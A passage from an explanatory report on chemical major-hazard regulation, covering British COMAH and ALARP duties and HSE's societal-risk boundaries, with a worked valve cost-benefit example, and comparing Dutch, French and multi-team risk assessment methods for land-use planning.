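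This did not help the developer, because the minister also found its evidence inadequate. SOG had not produced a full QRA covering the range of accidents, and it had assessed the risk of death but not explicitly the risk of a dangerous dose. So nobody had shown that the site belonged outside the inner zone, let alone the middle zone. The minister agreed that the societal risk was very high and an important consideration, but not a bar to development by itself.

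The homes complied with the council's safety policy and, apart from minor conflicts, with the local plan as a whole. The minister gave substantial weight to the new housing, the economic benefits, and the reuse of developed land together with better access. He decided against the scheme because he gave very substantial weight to the unresolved danger to future residents.

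## What do the numbers do under COMAH?

HSE sets its planning zones on the assumption that the operator has already taken every reasonably practicable precaution. The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH), which apply to British sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances, require the operator to take those precautions. The main COMAH duties fall on the company that runs the site, whereas the Dutch limit value binds the public bodies that decide on permits and plans.

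### A duty without a risk limit

The current version, *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015), came into force on 1 June 2015. *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration* (Rushton and Finch, 2018) quotes its two central duties. Regulation 5(1) requires operators to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and to reduce the harm to people and the environment if one happens. Under regulation 5(2), the operator must demonstrate to the competent authority that it has taken these measures. The competent authority is HSE working with the environmental regulator.

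For risks to people, HSE interprets "all measures necessary" as a duty to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Read literally, the phrase could require an operator to close the plant, since nothing else removes the risk entirely. HSE doesn't read it that way because, in *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*, it infers from the duty to limit the consequences of accidents that operators cannot eliminate every risk.

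Neither duty sets a maximum risk. Companies and inspectors compare risks with the bands in R2P2, HSE's 2001 framework, but these criteria are not laid down in law, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. In their experience as consultants, a site that uses its own criteria usually has to show that they are at least as strict as those in R2P2.

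The ALARP test comes from a court case, Edwards v National Coal Board (1949). The operator must weigh the risk that a measure would remove against the money, time and trouble it would take. The operator may leave the measure out only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk removed, so a measure is still compulsory when they only slightly outweigh it.

HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of major hazards and since withdrawn, set out what this means in practice:

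- If several measures are reasonably practicable, the operator must take all of them. It cannot choose a much cheaper option that protects people less.
- The operator must subtract any savings, such as lower repair costs, from the cost of the measure.
- If a measure moves risk to other people, the added risk counts against it. Storing a chemical in drums instead of a large tank may protect the neighbours but endanger the workers who change the drums.
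- The operator must keep looking for improvements, because new technology can make a measure reasonably practicable that was not so before.

### Good practice comes before the estimate

An operator cannot avoid a standard precaution by calculating that the risk is low. In R2P2, HSE expects operators to implement at least authoritative good practice, "irrespective of situation based risk estimates". Good practice includes approved codes, HSE guidance, recognised engineering standards and what well-run companies in the industry do.

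If an industry code required an automatic shut-off valve like the one at the invented plant, the company would normally have to fit it even if the calculated risk at X were one in a hundred million. A company with an older plant might have an argument against fitting it, because HSE accepted that a measure required on every new plant may cost too much to add to an existing one. Whether the argument succeeded would depend on the risk and the cost at that site.

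If good practice covers the hazard fully, the operator does not have to weigh costs and risks, because the people who agreed the standard have done so. But HSE warned its inspectors that most guidance for onshore industries did not deal adequately with risks to the public. A standard written to protect workers beside a tank may not be enough for people living 300 metres away.

The operator then has to list what more it could do to reduce the risk, which requires no probabilities, and explain why it has not taken those measures. The explanation may need numbers if the risk is high or the measure is expensive.

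### How casualty estimates set the depth of the safety report

COMAH divides sites into a lower and an upper tier by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold. An upper-tier operator must send the competent authority a safety report that includes a demonstration that it has taken all measures necessary. The operator must estimate how far major accidents would reach, how badly they would harm people and how likely they are, but the law does not set a maximum for the resulting risk.

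*COMAH Safety Reports*, HSE's instruction to assessors, explains the requirement by comparing two identical installations, one beside a field and the other beside a town. Their hazard range is the same, but the severity of an accident differs. Many operators had been reluctant to give casualty figures because safety reports go on a public register, but HSE's solicitors confirmed that HSE could legally insist on them.

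Operators may give the figures as a table of deaths and injuries, as bands, or as distances on a map with a description of the people within those distances. The bands for people at risk of death run from 1–5 and 5–20 up to more than 1,000. HSE noticed that operators could use the bands to make an accident look smaller, for example by placing one estimated to kill 50 to 150 people in the 20–100 band.

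The estimates determine how much evidence the operator has to provide. HSE's *Safety Report Assessment Guide* for highly flammable liquids, written for the earlier 1999 regulations, describes three levels of assessment:

- A **qualitative** assessment identifies the hazards and compares the precautions with standards and good practice.
- A **semi-quantitative** assessment also sorts accidents into broad categories of likelihood and severity.
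- A **quantitative** assessment calculates frequencies and harm, and compares the results with risk criteria.

The required level of risk analysis rises with the worst possible consequences and with the risk that remains after the existing precautions. Even at the highest level, HSE does not always expect full risk contours and an FN curve.

HSE's specialists also developed two quick tools so that assessors could check whether an operator had done enough analysis. ARICOMAH estimates societal risk from the largest number of people an accident could kill and the frequency of that accident. QuickFN is less approximate but covers only certain common substances, such as chlorine. The assessor can use the results to judge what kind of risk assessment to expect, how thorough the ALARP case should be, and how disproportionate a measure's cost should be to its benefit before the operator is excused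 from taking it.

### Which band is the plant in?

For individual risk, HSE used the R2P2 bands to decide what kind of ALARP case an operator needed. Below 1 in a million a year, the operator could rely on up-to-date codes and good practice. Between that and 1 in 10,000 a year for the public, it needed a site-specific case, with more depth as the risk rose. Above the upper value, no ALARP case was possible, and the operator had to reduce the risk almost regardless of cost.

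These bands use the risk of death, not the risk of a dangerous dose. At X, the location-based risk of death is 2.5 × 10^-6 a year, which is in the middle band and calls for a site-specific case. The case could be fairly short because this risk is 40 times below the upper value. But the result depends on who is at X. Under the earlier assumptions about shelter, a resident who spends a tenth of the time outdoors has a risk of death of 0.7 × 10^-6 a year, which is below one in a million. HSE told inspectors to consider hypothetical people at greatest risk, including people off site, so the operator cannot use the resident's risk if somebody else nearby is more exposed.

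In an undated presentation on a forthcoming industry guideline, *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH*, Neilson and Nicholls report that some operators also proposed lowering the figure by dividing a worker's risk by the number of shifts or teams, arguing that any one person was there only part of the time. Stanley and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, in which a company that allows a risk of 10^-5 for one person allows only 10^-6 each when ten people are exposed. The limit for individual risk does not depend on the number of people exposed, which belongs in the calculation of societal risk.

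In its flammable-liquids guide, HSE considers that the total risk to a person from several neighbouring sites must be ALARP and below 10^-4 a year. This is stricter than the ordinary planning tests in Britain and the Netherlands, which apply to each site separately. HSE acknowledges that R2P2 does not cover combined risk and tells assessors to consult its specialists if the issue arises.

HSE's second study of Canvey Island, published in 1981, shows how much room the middle band leaves for judgement. After improvements and better calculations, the estimated risks were about a twentieth of those in the first study, but the highest individual risk from all the sites together was about 3.5 × 10^-5 a year. HSE decided that the companies did not have to reduce it further. Critics thought this accepted too much risk. HSE replied that it was not tied to a particular number and that people should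 not automatically apply its Canvey judgement elsewhere.

### Two boundaries for potential loss of life

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (SPC/Permissioning/37) gave inspectors two boundaries for societal risk, expressed as potential loss of life (PLL). A PLL of 520 separated broadly acceptable risk from risk that was tolerable if ALARP, and a PLL above 75,000 was uncomfortably high. HSE has since withdrawn the guidance, so these boundaries show how it used numbers in the past and are not a current test.

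The guidance does not give a unit, but both figures fit chances per million per year (cpm) multiplied by deaths, or expected deaths per million years. A line with a slope of -1 through the R2P2 point of 50 deaths at 200 cpm is 10,000/N cpm. Adding its values at 1 death, 2 deaths, 3 deaths and so on gives the PLL:

10,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 75,000

The lower line is a hundred times lower, at 100/N cpm. Adding its values up to 100 deaths gives:

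100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 520

The upper boundary is thus about one death every 13 years on average, and the lower one about one death every 1,900 years. The PLL boundaries are 144 times apart, although the lines are only 100 times apart. The difference apparently arises because HSE stopped the lower sum at 100 deaths. If it had continued to 1,000 deaths, the lower boundary would have been about 750 deaths per million years.

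The invented plant has a PLL of 270, so its societal risk would have counted as broadly acceptable. But its risk at 100 deaths is ten times the Dutch orientation value.

The plant's FN curve is also slightly above HSE's lower line. At 150 deaths, the curve is at 1 cpm and the line is at 0.67, and at 12 deaths, the curve is at 11 cpm and the line is at 8.3. The plant still passes on PLL because the boundary of 520 is based on many smaller accidents that this plant does not have. An assessor who looked only at PLL would therefore ask for less evidence than one who compared the curve with the line.

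The upper boundary has the same weakness. A plant whose only possible accident kills 50 people once in a thousand years on average would have a PLL of 50 × 1,000 = 50,000. That is below 75,000, but the accident is five times as frequent as R2P2 allows. Ireland's lower draft limit of 10,000 would rule out such a plant.

HSE warned inspectors that the inputs to its screening tools could be very uncertain and that the results were only an indication. PLL is still reasonable for deciding how closely to examine a safety report, but given this uncertainty, using these boundaries to decide that a plant needs no further measures would be risky.

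### How much must the operator spend on a valve?

The shut-off valve would reduce the frequency of accident A from 10 cpm to 2 cpm. Accident A kills 12 people, so the valve would prevent 8 × 12 = 96 deaths per million years, or 9.6 × 10^-5 a year. In the withdrawn guidance, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. If the valve lasts 30 years and future benefits are not discounted, its benefit is:

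9.6 × 10^-5 × 30 × £1.65 million ≈ £4,750

HSE then multiplied the benefit by a proportion factor to find the point at which the cost became grossly disproportionate. With a factor of 10, the operator would have to fit the valve unless it cost more than about £47,500.

An operator doing this calculation today would need an up-to-date value for preventing a death, because the justified cost is proportional to it. With a factor of 10, each £1 million of that value adds £28,800 to the justified cost, so a value of £3 million would give £86,400.

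HSE's two withdrawn documents differed slightly on the proportion factor. SPC/Permissioning/37 gave 10 as a suggested upper value, while its companion policy set a minimum of 10 at the boundary of the unacceptable band. Close to the broadly acceptable band, the factor could be as low as 1 or 2, and in between it was a matter of professional judgement.

The risk at X is near the bottom of the middle band, so a factor of 10 is probably too high for this plant. With a factor of 2, the operator would have to spend at most about £9,500. If the valve cost £20,000, about four times its calculated benefit, two inspectors who agreed on the risk could still disagree about whether to require it.

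They might also disagree about the risk. HSE told inspectors that an accident frequency could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If accident A were ten times as frequent as estimated and the valve still prevented 80% of cases, the valve's benefit would be £47,500 before any proportion factor was applied. HSE therefore expected operators to be cautious. When the uncertainty was large, or the worst accident could kill many people, it expected them to take any measure that seemed reasonable at first sight.

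The calculation so far counts only deaths. HSE noted that the benefits could also include avoiding clean-up costs, damage to the plant and higher insurance premiums. Neilson and Nicholls also include serious injuries in their cost-benefit method. Counting any of these could justify a more expensive valve.

The result also changes if the large estate is built and each accident kills 100 more people.

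| | Before the estate | After the estate |
|---|---|---|
| PLL without the valve, in deaths per million years | 270 | 1,370 |
| PLL with the valve | 174 | 474 |
| Deaths the valve prevents, per million years | 96 | 896 |
| Benefit over 30 years | £4,750 | £44,350 |
| Highest cost justified with a factor of 10 | £47,500 | £443,500 |

The estate would push the plant above the old lower PLL boundary, and the valve would bring it back below. The estate would also make the valve worth more than nine times as much, although the tank, the valve and the chance of a leak would not change. A company with good reason not to fit the valve could therefore lose that reason because somebody else built homes.

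HSE would not object to the estate, because X is in the outer zone. A Dutch municipality would have to secure the valve before it allowed the homes, but a British planning authority could allow them first and leave the operator to reconsider the valve afterwards.

### What guidance applies now?

HSE's page for SPC/Permissioning/37, last updated in January 2026, lists no replacement. HSE has also withdrawn the companion policy. In June 2025, HSE said it was reviewing its 2001 general ALARP guidelines for inspectors and republishing the R2P2 framework as web pages, and that it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

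Assessors of safety reports have a manual written for the 2015 regulations, listed in HSE's *Competent Authority procedures and delivery guides*. It includes criteria for judging the operator's predictions of accidents and their effects. According to Stanley and colleagues, the manual says that risk assessments for major-accident sites should consider individual and societal risk and compare them with suitable criteria. The flammable-liquids guide is also still available and repeats the R2P2 criterion of 50 deaths.

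An industry guideline may soon fill some of the gap. In 2020, trade associations asked HSE to clarify what it expected from risk assessments under COMAH. The Chemical and Downstream Oil Industries Forum, in which companies and regulators work together, then began writing a common method. Neilson, HSE's head of major hazard risk assessment, and Nicholls, a consultant, describe its main steps:

1. The operator identifies the major accidents that could happen and calculates their frequencies and effects.
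2. It adds up the risks from the whole site, including the risk of serious injury, and compares the individual and societal risks with HSE's criteria.
3. If the risks are tolerable, it lists further measures for each accident and compares their costs with their benefits, using a disproportion factor.
4. It tests whether different assumptions would change the result, then sets dates for the measures that are justified.

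The operator has to meet good practice before it reaches the third step, so it cannot use a favourable cost-benefit result to justify leaving out a standard precaution. Discounting future benefits is optional.

The guideline was still out for consultation when *New CDOIF Risk Assessment Guidance is coming* appeared in Chemical Industry Journal, and ESR Technology, a safety consultancy, still called it forthcoming in August 2026. A consultancy that helped develop the guideline wrote the article, and predicts that the regulator will expect operators to follow the guideline once it is published. Both consultancies sell help with the new method, so they benefit if operators prepare for it. But the prediction is plausible, because the guideline is meant to establish good practice, which HSE treats as the minimum.

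### The 50 sites above the societal-risk point

After COMAH first took effect in 1999, upper-tier operators had to report how likely major accidents were and how many people they could harm. HSE used this information to estimate the societal risk around all COMAH sites. O'Donnell (2009) reports in *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment for Land Use* that about 50 of some 1,400 sites exceeded the R2P2 criterion for intolerable societal risk.

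If HSE had treated this criterion as a limit, like the upper value for individual risk, operators at about one in 28 sites would have had to reduce the risk almost regardless of cost or stop the activity. Instead, HSE started a programme to decide how to use societal risk.

A large majority of respondents to a 2007 public consultation favoured considering societal risk, both in on-site safety measures and in planning decisions. HSE then set up trials with three local planning authorities, covering seven major-hazard sites. The trials calculated the risk to the existing population and to the population expected once local development plans had been carried out. HSE hoped to introduce the new approach in 2010/11 for both planning and accident prevention, if other government departments agreed.

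The trials also covered whether to give large accidents extra weight. O'Donnell cites research that found little evidence that the public objects to an accident simply because it kills many people at once. People seemed more concerned about accidents that they dreaded, that suggested further dangers to come, or for which a company or government was to blame. Opinion in the project therefore favoured, on balance, leaving aversion to large accidents out of the risk calculation and considering it in the decision.

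The rollout does not seem to have gone as planned. In SPC/Permissioning/37, which Stanley and colleagues date to 2012, HSE told inspectors that its policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. Operators were to make cheap or reasonably priced improvements voluntarily, and larger improvements could wait until old equipment needed replacing. In 2018, Stanley and colleagues wrote that the government still had to decide how to use societal risk in practice, and that there was no agreement to use it in planning.

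This policy was hard to reconcile with HSE's account of the law. In the companion policy, HSE told inspectors to consider individual and societal risk separately and said that operators must take a measure if it was reasonably practicable on either basis. A technical advisory group on societal risk had similarly concluded that if an accident could harm more than one person, an operator who ignored societal risk might not have shown that it complied with the law.

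The distinction matters for a site where each neighbour's risk is low but thousands of people live nearby. Under the companion policy, a valve that prevents enough deaths among them would be compulsory. Under SPC/Permissioning/37, an inspector would only encourage the operator to fit it, unless good practice or individual risk required it. The withdrawal of both documents does not show which approach HSE now prefers.

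There were practical arguments for holding back. The chemical industry feared that strict criteria would put British companies at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. A site's benefits, such as local jobs and national supply, were also relevant, but HSE considered them outside its remit. Many of the people at risk might have moved in after the plant opened. These arguments support giving an operator time, or having ministers decide the hardest cases, more than they support leaving an affordable measure voluntary, because the ALARP test already excuses an operator from measures that cost far too much.

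### From a judgement to an enforceable order

An upper-tier operator cannot start building or running a new site until it has received the competent authority's conclusions on its safety report. The same applies to changes that alter the site's stock of dangerous substances. The authority can therefore question a risk estimate before the operator has spent most of its money, when safety measures are usually cheaper to add than at an existing plant.

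The whole assessment team decides whether the operator has made its ALARP case. Under regulation 22 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, the authority must then send the operator its conclusions within a reasonable time or, if necessary, prohibit all or part of the site from operating. An operator who disagrees with a regulatory decision can challenge it through a procedure that the authority and industry developed together.

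Regulation 23 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* requires the authority to prohibit operation if the operator's measures to prevent or limit major accidents are "seriously deficient". The authority may also prohibit operation if the operator has failed to submit certain required documents. The prohibition can cover the whole site or only one installation, such as a storage tank.

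The test for compulsory prohibition is therefore the state of the operator's measures, not a risk figure. A calculated risk to a neighbour of 2 × 10^-4 a year, twice HSE's upper value for the public, would be strong evidence that the measures were inadequate, but the authority would still have to conclude that they were seriously deficient. It could reach the same conclusion about a plant with a low calculated risk if, for example, the calculation relied on a shut-off valve that no longer worked.

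HSE follows up lesser deficiencies through inspection. Inspectors can use their general powers under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 to serve an improvement notice, which gives the operator a deadline for correcting a breach. If an inspector concluded that fitting the valve at the invented plant was reasonably practicable, the notice could require the operator to fit it or provide equivalent protection. Inspectors could then check the valve without recalculating PLL.

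The authority can also prosecute. The Environment Agency's *Control of major accident hazards COMAH offences* treats COMAH as the most appropriate law to use for major accidents, although many sites also have environmental permits with their own offences.

The burden of proof in a prosecution makes the ALARP duty stricter than it may appear. Rushton and Finch quote section 40 of the 1974 Act, under which the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, so the prosecution does not have to prove that a further measure was worth its cost. If the invented plant's operator decided against the valve and accident A then happened, the operator would have to justify that decision in court.

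Rushton and Finch argue that, on a strict reading of the 1949 judgement, only a defence prepared before the accident would help. An operator that first worked out the valve's cost and benefit after 12 people had died would be in a weak position, even if the valve turned out to cost far more than £47,500. A safety report can provide the necessary record if the people in charge have read it. Rushton and Finch describe one report that went only to the company's safety manager and the control room, so it was unclear how the directors could have known and accepted its conclusions.

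## Can the calculated line bear the weight of a legal decision?

A COMAH inspector who doubts a risk estimate can ask for more evidence or another safety measure. A Dutch municipality has less discretion, because it must refuse a home where the calculated risk is 1.1 × 10^-6 a year but may allow one at 0.9 × 10^-6. A small error in the calculation can therefore determine what an owner may do with their land.

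A calculated line is accurate if the calculated risk is close to the real one, and repeatable if two competent analysts get the same result for the same plant. It can be repeatable without being accurate, like bathroom scales that always read two kilograms too high. It provides legal certainty if companies, developers and residents can work out in advance what the authority will have to decide.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

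From 1998 to 2001, the ASSURANCE project tested repeatability by having seven European teams assess the same ammonia store. The teams came from HSE, the Dutch research organisation TNO, the French risk institute INERIS and four other bodies. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results.

The store had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten 100-tonne pressurised tanks, a ship terminal, a pipeline and a truck loading station. All the teams received the same documents and could ask the staff questions. The coordinators changed the surroundings to hide the plant's identity and invented a denser population to make differences easier to see.

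Six teams calculated frequencies, while the seventh counted how many independent safeguards would have to fail. Five teams produced comparable risk contours, and the table gives the radius of a circle with the same area as each contour. The last column gives the distance at which a burst pressurised tank could kill 1% of people in stable weather with little wind.

| Team | 10^-5 contour | 10^-6 contour | Reach of a burst tank |
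|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 565 m | 1,325 m | 1,650 m |
| 2 | 125 m | 925 m | 820 m |
| 3 | 1,310 m | 1,676 m | 3,800 m |
| 4 | 545 m | 820 m | 1,360 m |
| 5 | 530 m | 1,150 m | 570 m |
| 7 | Not comparable | Not comparable | 705 m |

Under the Dutch limit for homes, Team 4's contour would keep about 2.1 km² free of housing and Team 3's about 8.8 km². If the contours were circles, a developer who wanted to build homes 1,000 metres from the plant could get permission using Team 2's or Team 4's figures, but not those of the other three teams.

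The teams also disagreed about societal risk. For accidents with a frequency of 10^-5 a year, their estimates of the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000. But they all placed the plant above the Dutch orientation value, because the hypothetical population nearby was so large. A wide spread in estimates affects a decision less when the plant's risk is far from the limit.

### What separated the teams

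The frequencies differed even more than the distances. One team estimated that the arm connecting a truck to the plant would break or come loose once in 270 years on average, and another estimated once in almost seven million years. Yet the six teams mostly agreed on which accidents were the most and least likely, so their work would have been more useful for setting priorities than for drawing a boundary.

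Many of the differences arose because the teams had counted different lengths of pipe, assumed different hours of use, or taken different figures from the same database. When the coordinators had them recalculate the frequencies with common assumptions, the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest for one 10-inch pipe fell from 20,000 to about six.

For the truck arm, the ratio fell only from about 25,000 to about 14,000, mainly because of one team's estimate. That team considered faulty connections and trucks that move while still attached separately, and relied on its own judgement because it had no generic data for these causes. Its estimate was an outlier, but it may also have covered more of the ways the arm can fail.

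Lauridsen and colleagues write that the remaining estimates mostly differed by a factor of 10 to 100, but in their final table the estimates for the bursting of a truck's tank still differ by a factor of about 3,100.

The teams also disagreed about what would happen after a leak. Their estimates of how much refrigerated ammonia would evaporate if a ship spilled it on water ranged from 8% to 60%. Some took the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that its entire contents escaped at once, while others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid.

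An authority can tell every team to use the same pipe length and definition of a rupture. It could also tell them to assume that 30% of the ammonia evaporates, which would make their results agree without adding to what anyone knows about how ammonia behaves on water.

### One manual and one program

The Netherlands had a similar experience. RIVM's *Benchmark risk analysis models* (2002) compared five sets of Dutch tools on a hypothetical plant. *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning* (van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues, 2013) reports that the results could differ greatly even though the tools shared the same official handbooks. The legislature did not want the choice of model or expert to decide whether a plant met the limit value.

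In 2006 the government therefore selected SAFETI-NL, a restricted version of the commercial program SAFETI. Analysts can still run the same program with different settings. About ten years before ASSURANCE, in another European exercise on an ammonia installation, the consultancy Technica planned to run SAFETI both quickly with default options and in more detail, according to CORDIS, the EU's research database. The Dutch manual therefore also sets the accidents, their frequencies and most other inputs.

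Companies have to submit their input files with the report so that an authority can repeat the calculation. Uijt de Haag and colleagues at RIVM write that the files and the report sometimes contained different data, often because of copying errors.

The analyst still has to decide how to represent a complicated plant. By 2010, about 190 organisations had a licence, which required one employee to take a four-day course. Together they did only about 250 calculations a year, so most had little practice, and the quality of their work varied widely. Some analysts used default values and left out the liquid that would flow from connected pipes. In 2013 the authorities decided to have a few expert groups approve the calculations.

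### Where one standard frequency comes from

The Dutch frequency for a pressure vessel failing all at once was 5 × 10^-7 a year, or one failure in two million years of operation. After an extensive investigation, van Xanten and colleagues traced it to three studies from 1969, 1974 and 1975, which mainly concerned steam vessels. A 1982 risk study of six industrial sites near Rotterdam then cut the frequency by at least a factor of ten without thoroughly justifying the change. The reduced figure influenced the official manual of 2009.

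Under an earlier Dutch handbook, analysts had to add 5 × 10^-6 a year to the frequency if they could not exclude collisions or human errors such as overfilling. That would have made the frequency 11 times as high. The 2009 manual omits the addition because it assumes that standard safety provisions are in place.

After the recalculation in ASSURANCE, three teams arrived at 10^-6 a year for two pressurised tanks, which matches the standard figure of 5 × 10^-7 each. The project's data sources included both the 1974 survey and the study near Rotterdam, so the agreement may only reflect the same old data. Another team's estimate was 13 times higher.

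RIVM's own specialists accept much of this criticism. Uijt de Haag and colleagues write that most of the manual's data were collected in the 1980s, some as early as the 1960s, and that the reasons for particular choices are not always well documented. Better data are hard to obtain because failures are rare. If the standard figure were right, 10,000 vessels would together have one such failure every 200 years on average. RIVM has since developed a revision procedure that requires analysts to record their sources and reasoning, and it aims to use a cautious upper estimate where possible.

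### A repeatable answer may be wrong

Van Xanten and his co-authors presented an evaluation by the Hazardous Substances Council, a Dutch advisory body. They examined one accident in detail, the bursting of an LPG road tanker at a filling station. When the tanker bursts, the LPG boils off almost instantly and can burn as a fireball.

At a station that sells 1,000 m³ a year and receives uninsulated tankers, the calculated 10^-6 contour lies 50 metres from the filling point. If the tanker were 50% more likely to burst, the contour would be at 100 metres, and if it were ten times as likely, at 190 metres. The prescribed method always gives 50 metres because analysts may not change the burst frequency. The Council calls this robustness "artificially high" because it comes from a policy decision and hides how sensitive the result is.

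The Dutch method includes only a few accidents for each installation, so the calculated risk may hardly change over hundreds of metres. A slight increase in accident frequency can then move the contour a long way, much further than it would where the risk falls steeply with distance.

Some of the errors may make the contour too large. For a fixed installation, HSE's frequency for this kind of burst was 40 to 140 times the Dutch one, which suggests that the Dutch contour was too close to the installation. But the Dutch assumptions about burns were more pessimistic. They put the radius of the area where at least half of the people would die at 200 metres, compared with 130 metres using HSE's dose relation and 70 metres using one from a standard textbook. Repeating the calculation cannot show whether these differences cancel out.

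The Council also objected that a company gets little or no credit for extra safety measures. The shut-off valve at the invented plant acts after a leak has started, so an analyst could include it as a branch in the calculation. Suppose the company instead paid for better corrosion inspections, which prevented just as many accidents. Unless the company could justify a different frequency, accident A would stay at the standard 10^-5 a year and the calculated risk at X at 2.5 × 10^-6. The municipality would still have to refuse the homes, although their residents would be as safe as with the valve.

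A year later, *Risk evaluation in Dutch land-use planning* (van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues, 2014) repeated the conclusion that the method gives no reliable picture of safety. The evidence is strong for LPG tankers and pressure vessels. The Council considered these faults typical of the whole method but did not examine other accidents in the same depth.

### What a prescribed method delivers

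Supporters of the Dutch method can accept these faults and still defend it. Two companies with the same tank have to use the same failure frequency, and neither can shop around for a consultant with a more favourable model. A developer can check the result before buying land. If a neighbour goes to court, the judge can check whether the authority followed the prescribed method without having to choose between two experts.

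The evidence best supports the claim about repeatability. Uijt de Haag and colleagues found that calculations had become much more uniform and that authorities and companies argued less about them. They were partly judging their own work, because RIVM manages the method. They reported no new benchmark in which several consultants used SAFETI-NL on the same plant, so the remaining spread in results is unknown.

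Legal certainty improved too, as long as the method stayed the same. But each software update required a change in the legislation and a survey of its effects on land use, and by 2013 the Dutch version of the software had fallen behind the international one. The authorities could keep the calculated line stable or update the method with new science, but an update might make a lawful situation unlawful.

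RIVM's evaluation does not show that the method is accurate. It describes the validity of the accident frequencies as limited and warns that users may mistake uniform results for accurate ones.

The law allows a company to propose a better model, but the company has to show that the difference matters to the planning decision, validate the model, document it so that others can reproduce the results, and make it available to competitors. In the first five years, RIVM recorded two such requests. It rejected one for lack of information. The model in the other request, which predicted shorter flames at a gas-processing site, was acceptable if other companies could use it too.

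### One fuel depot under French and Dutch rules

France gives companies more freedom by letting them choose their own method and justify it to the authorities. *Benchmark study for a flammable liquid depot* (Lenoble, Kooi and Antoine, 2011) compared the French and Dutch systems on a fictitious site, with INERIS applying the French rules and RIVM the Dutch ones.

In France, the plant operator puts each possible accident in a probability class. The lowest is E (below 10^-5 a year), followed by D (10^-5 to 10^-4), and the highest is A (above 10^-2). The operator then counts the people within the distances at which the accident would kill 5% of those exposed, kill 1%, or cause irreversible injury. A matrix of probability and severity determines whether the site may operate. For land use, the authorities add up the probability classes at each place and draw a map with seven hazard levels.

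The depot at first failed the matrix because a pipe rupture could cause a fire that mainly threatened workers at a neighbouring waste plant. French guidance allows an operator to leave such workers out of the count if the two sites share an emergency plan. Once INERIS assumed a shared plan, the depot no longer had an unacceptable accident, even though the pipe and the fire were unchanged. The operator still had to consider further measures.

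The two teams found largely the same area unsuitable for new building. Under the French rules the authorities would expropriate an isolated house inside that area, but under the Dutch rules the house could stay, because the Bevi put scattered homes in the class with weaker protection.

The teams had reached this similar result by considering different accidents. The Dutch contour depended mainly on the assumption that a storage tank could empty in ten minutes and produce a large flammable cloud. INERIS excluded such a release and considered explosions inside tanks and in crowded parts of the site. It treated slow accidents separately because people would have time to leave.

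The match is probably due in part to where the two countries set their thresholds. The French rules generally ban new building out to the distance at which a class D accident would kill 1% of those exposed. Such an accident happens at most once in 10,000 years, so the risk of death at that distance is at most 10^-4 × 0.01 = 10^-6 a year, the Dutch limit. For a single class E accident, the ban extends to the distance at which 5% would die, where the risk is at most 5 × 10^-7 a year. The real risk could be much lower in both cases. A comparison at one invented depot also cannot show that the methods would agree elsewhere, or that either is accurate.

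The study also shows how much the Dutch line can depend on one standard figure. At the depot's south-east corner, the calculated risk was 5.3 × 10^-7 a year, all of it from ten-minute releases from two tanks. The standard frequency for such a release was 5 × 10^-6 a year, whatever the tank's design or alarms. If RIVM doubled that figure, the risk at the corner would rise to 1.06 × 10^-6, just above the limit for homes. Lenoble and colleagues call the difficulty of crediting safety measures one of the most important disadvantages of the Dutch method. One of them, Kooi, also co-wrote RIVM's evaluation.

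### Other ways to draw the line

A regulator that does not want to rely on a full risk calculation has several alternatives.

| Approach | What determines the line | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance | A table of substances, quantities and equipment | Anyone can look it up | It may fit an unusual site badly |
| Consequence-based zone | The reach of the worst credible accident | No need to calculate a frequency | It often takes up more land, and making the accident rarer may not shrink it |
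| French classes | Broad probability classes and levels of harm | The operator can count its own safeguards | More depends on the operator's judgement |
| Prescribed QRA | Standard frequencies in one program | Similar sites get similar results | Uncertainty and extra safety measures are easy to overlook |

Fixed distances suit small, common installations. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency notes that they are often cautious and that authorities mostly use them to find cases that need a closer look. They are easy to apply, but somebody has to calculate them first. The risk of a road tanker bursting determines the safety distance at LPG stations, so an error in the assumed frequency of bursts could affect every station in the country.

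Consequence-based zones avoid disputes about exact frequencies, but the authority still has to decide which accidents are credible. When Finland was drafting such rules, it planned to let operators exclude an accident only if they could show that they would prevent it in every case.

The ASSURANCE figures also provide no evidence that consequence-based zones are more repeatable. For the burst pressurised tank, the longest distance was almost seven times the shortest, while the largest 10^-6 contour had only twice the radius of the smallest. A consequence-based zone can depend on how the analyst models a single accident, whereas a risk contour combines many accidents.

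The French classes give operators more reason to improve safety. In INERIS's method, a safeguard that fails in 1% to 10% of cases moves an accident into a frequency band ten times lower. The safeguard must be independent of the accident it prevents, effective, fast enough, and possible to maintain and test. An extra alarm that leaves the Dutch contour unchanged could therefore help a French operator keep its permit. But a working group at each site estimates the frequencies, and another group might judge the same alarm differently.

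Broad classes also mean that a small difference in frequency near a boundary can change the decision. If an accident would put five people within the 5% distance, the French matrix allows it at 0.9 × 10^-4 a year, provided that the operator takes all practicable measures, but makes it unacceptable at 1.1 × 10^-4 a year.

One of the Council's proposals was to keep the prescribed calculation but add information about the particular site. At the invented plant, the municipality could use the standard frequency to decide whether to allow homes at X, while the permit authority used a separate study to decide whether to require better inspections. This would keep the land-use decision predictable and could make the neighbours safer. But the inspections would not move the contour, so the company would have to pay for them without freeing any land for housing.

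## What happens when people already live inside the line, or the line moves?

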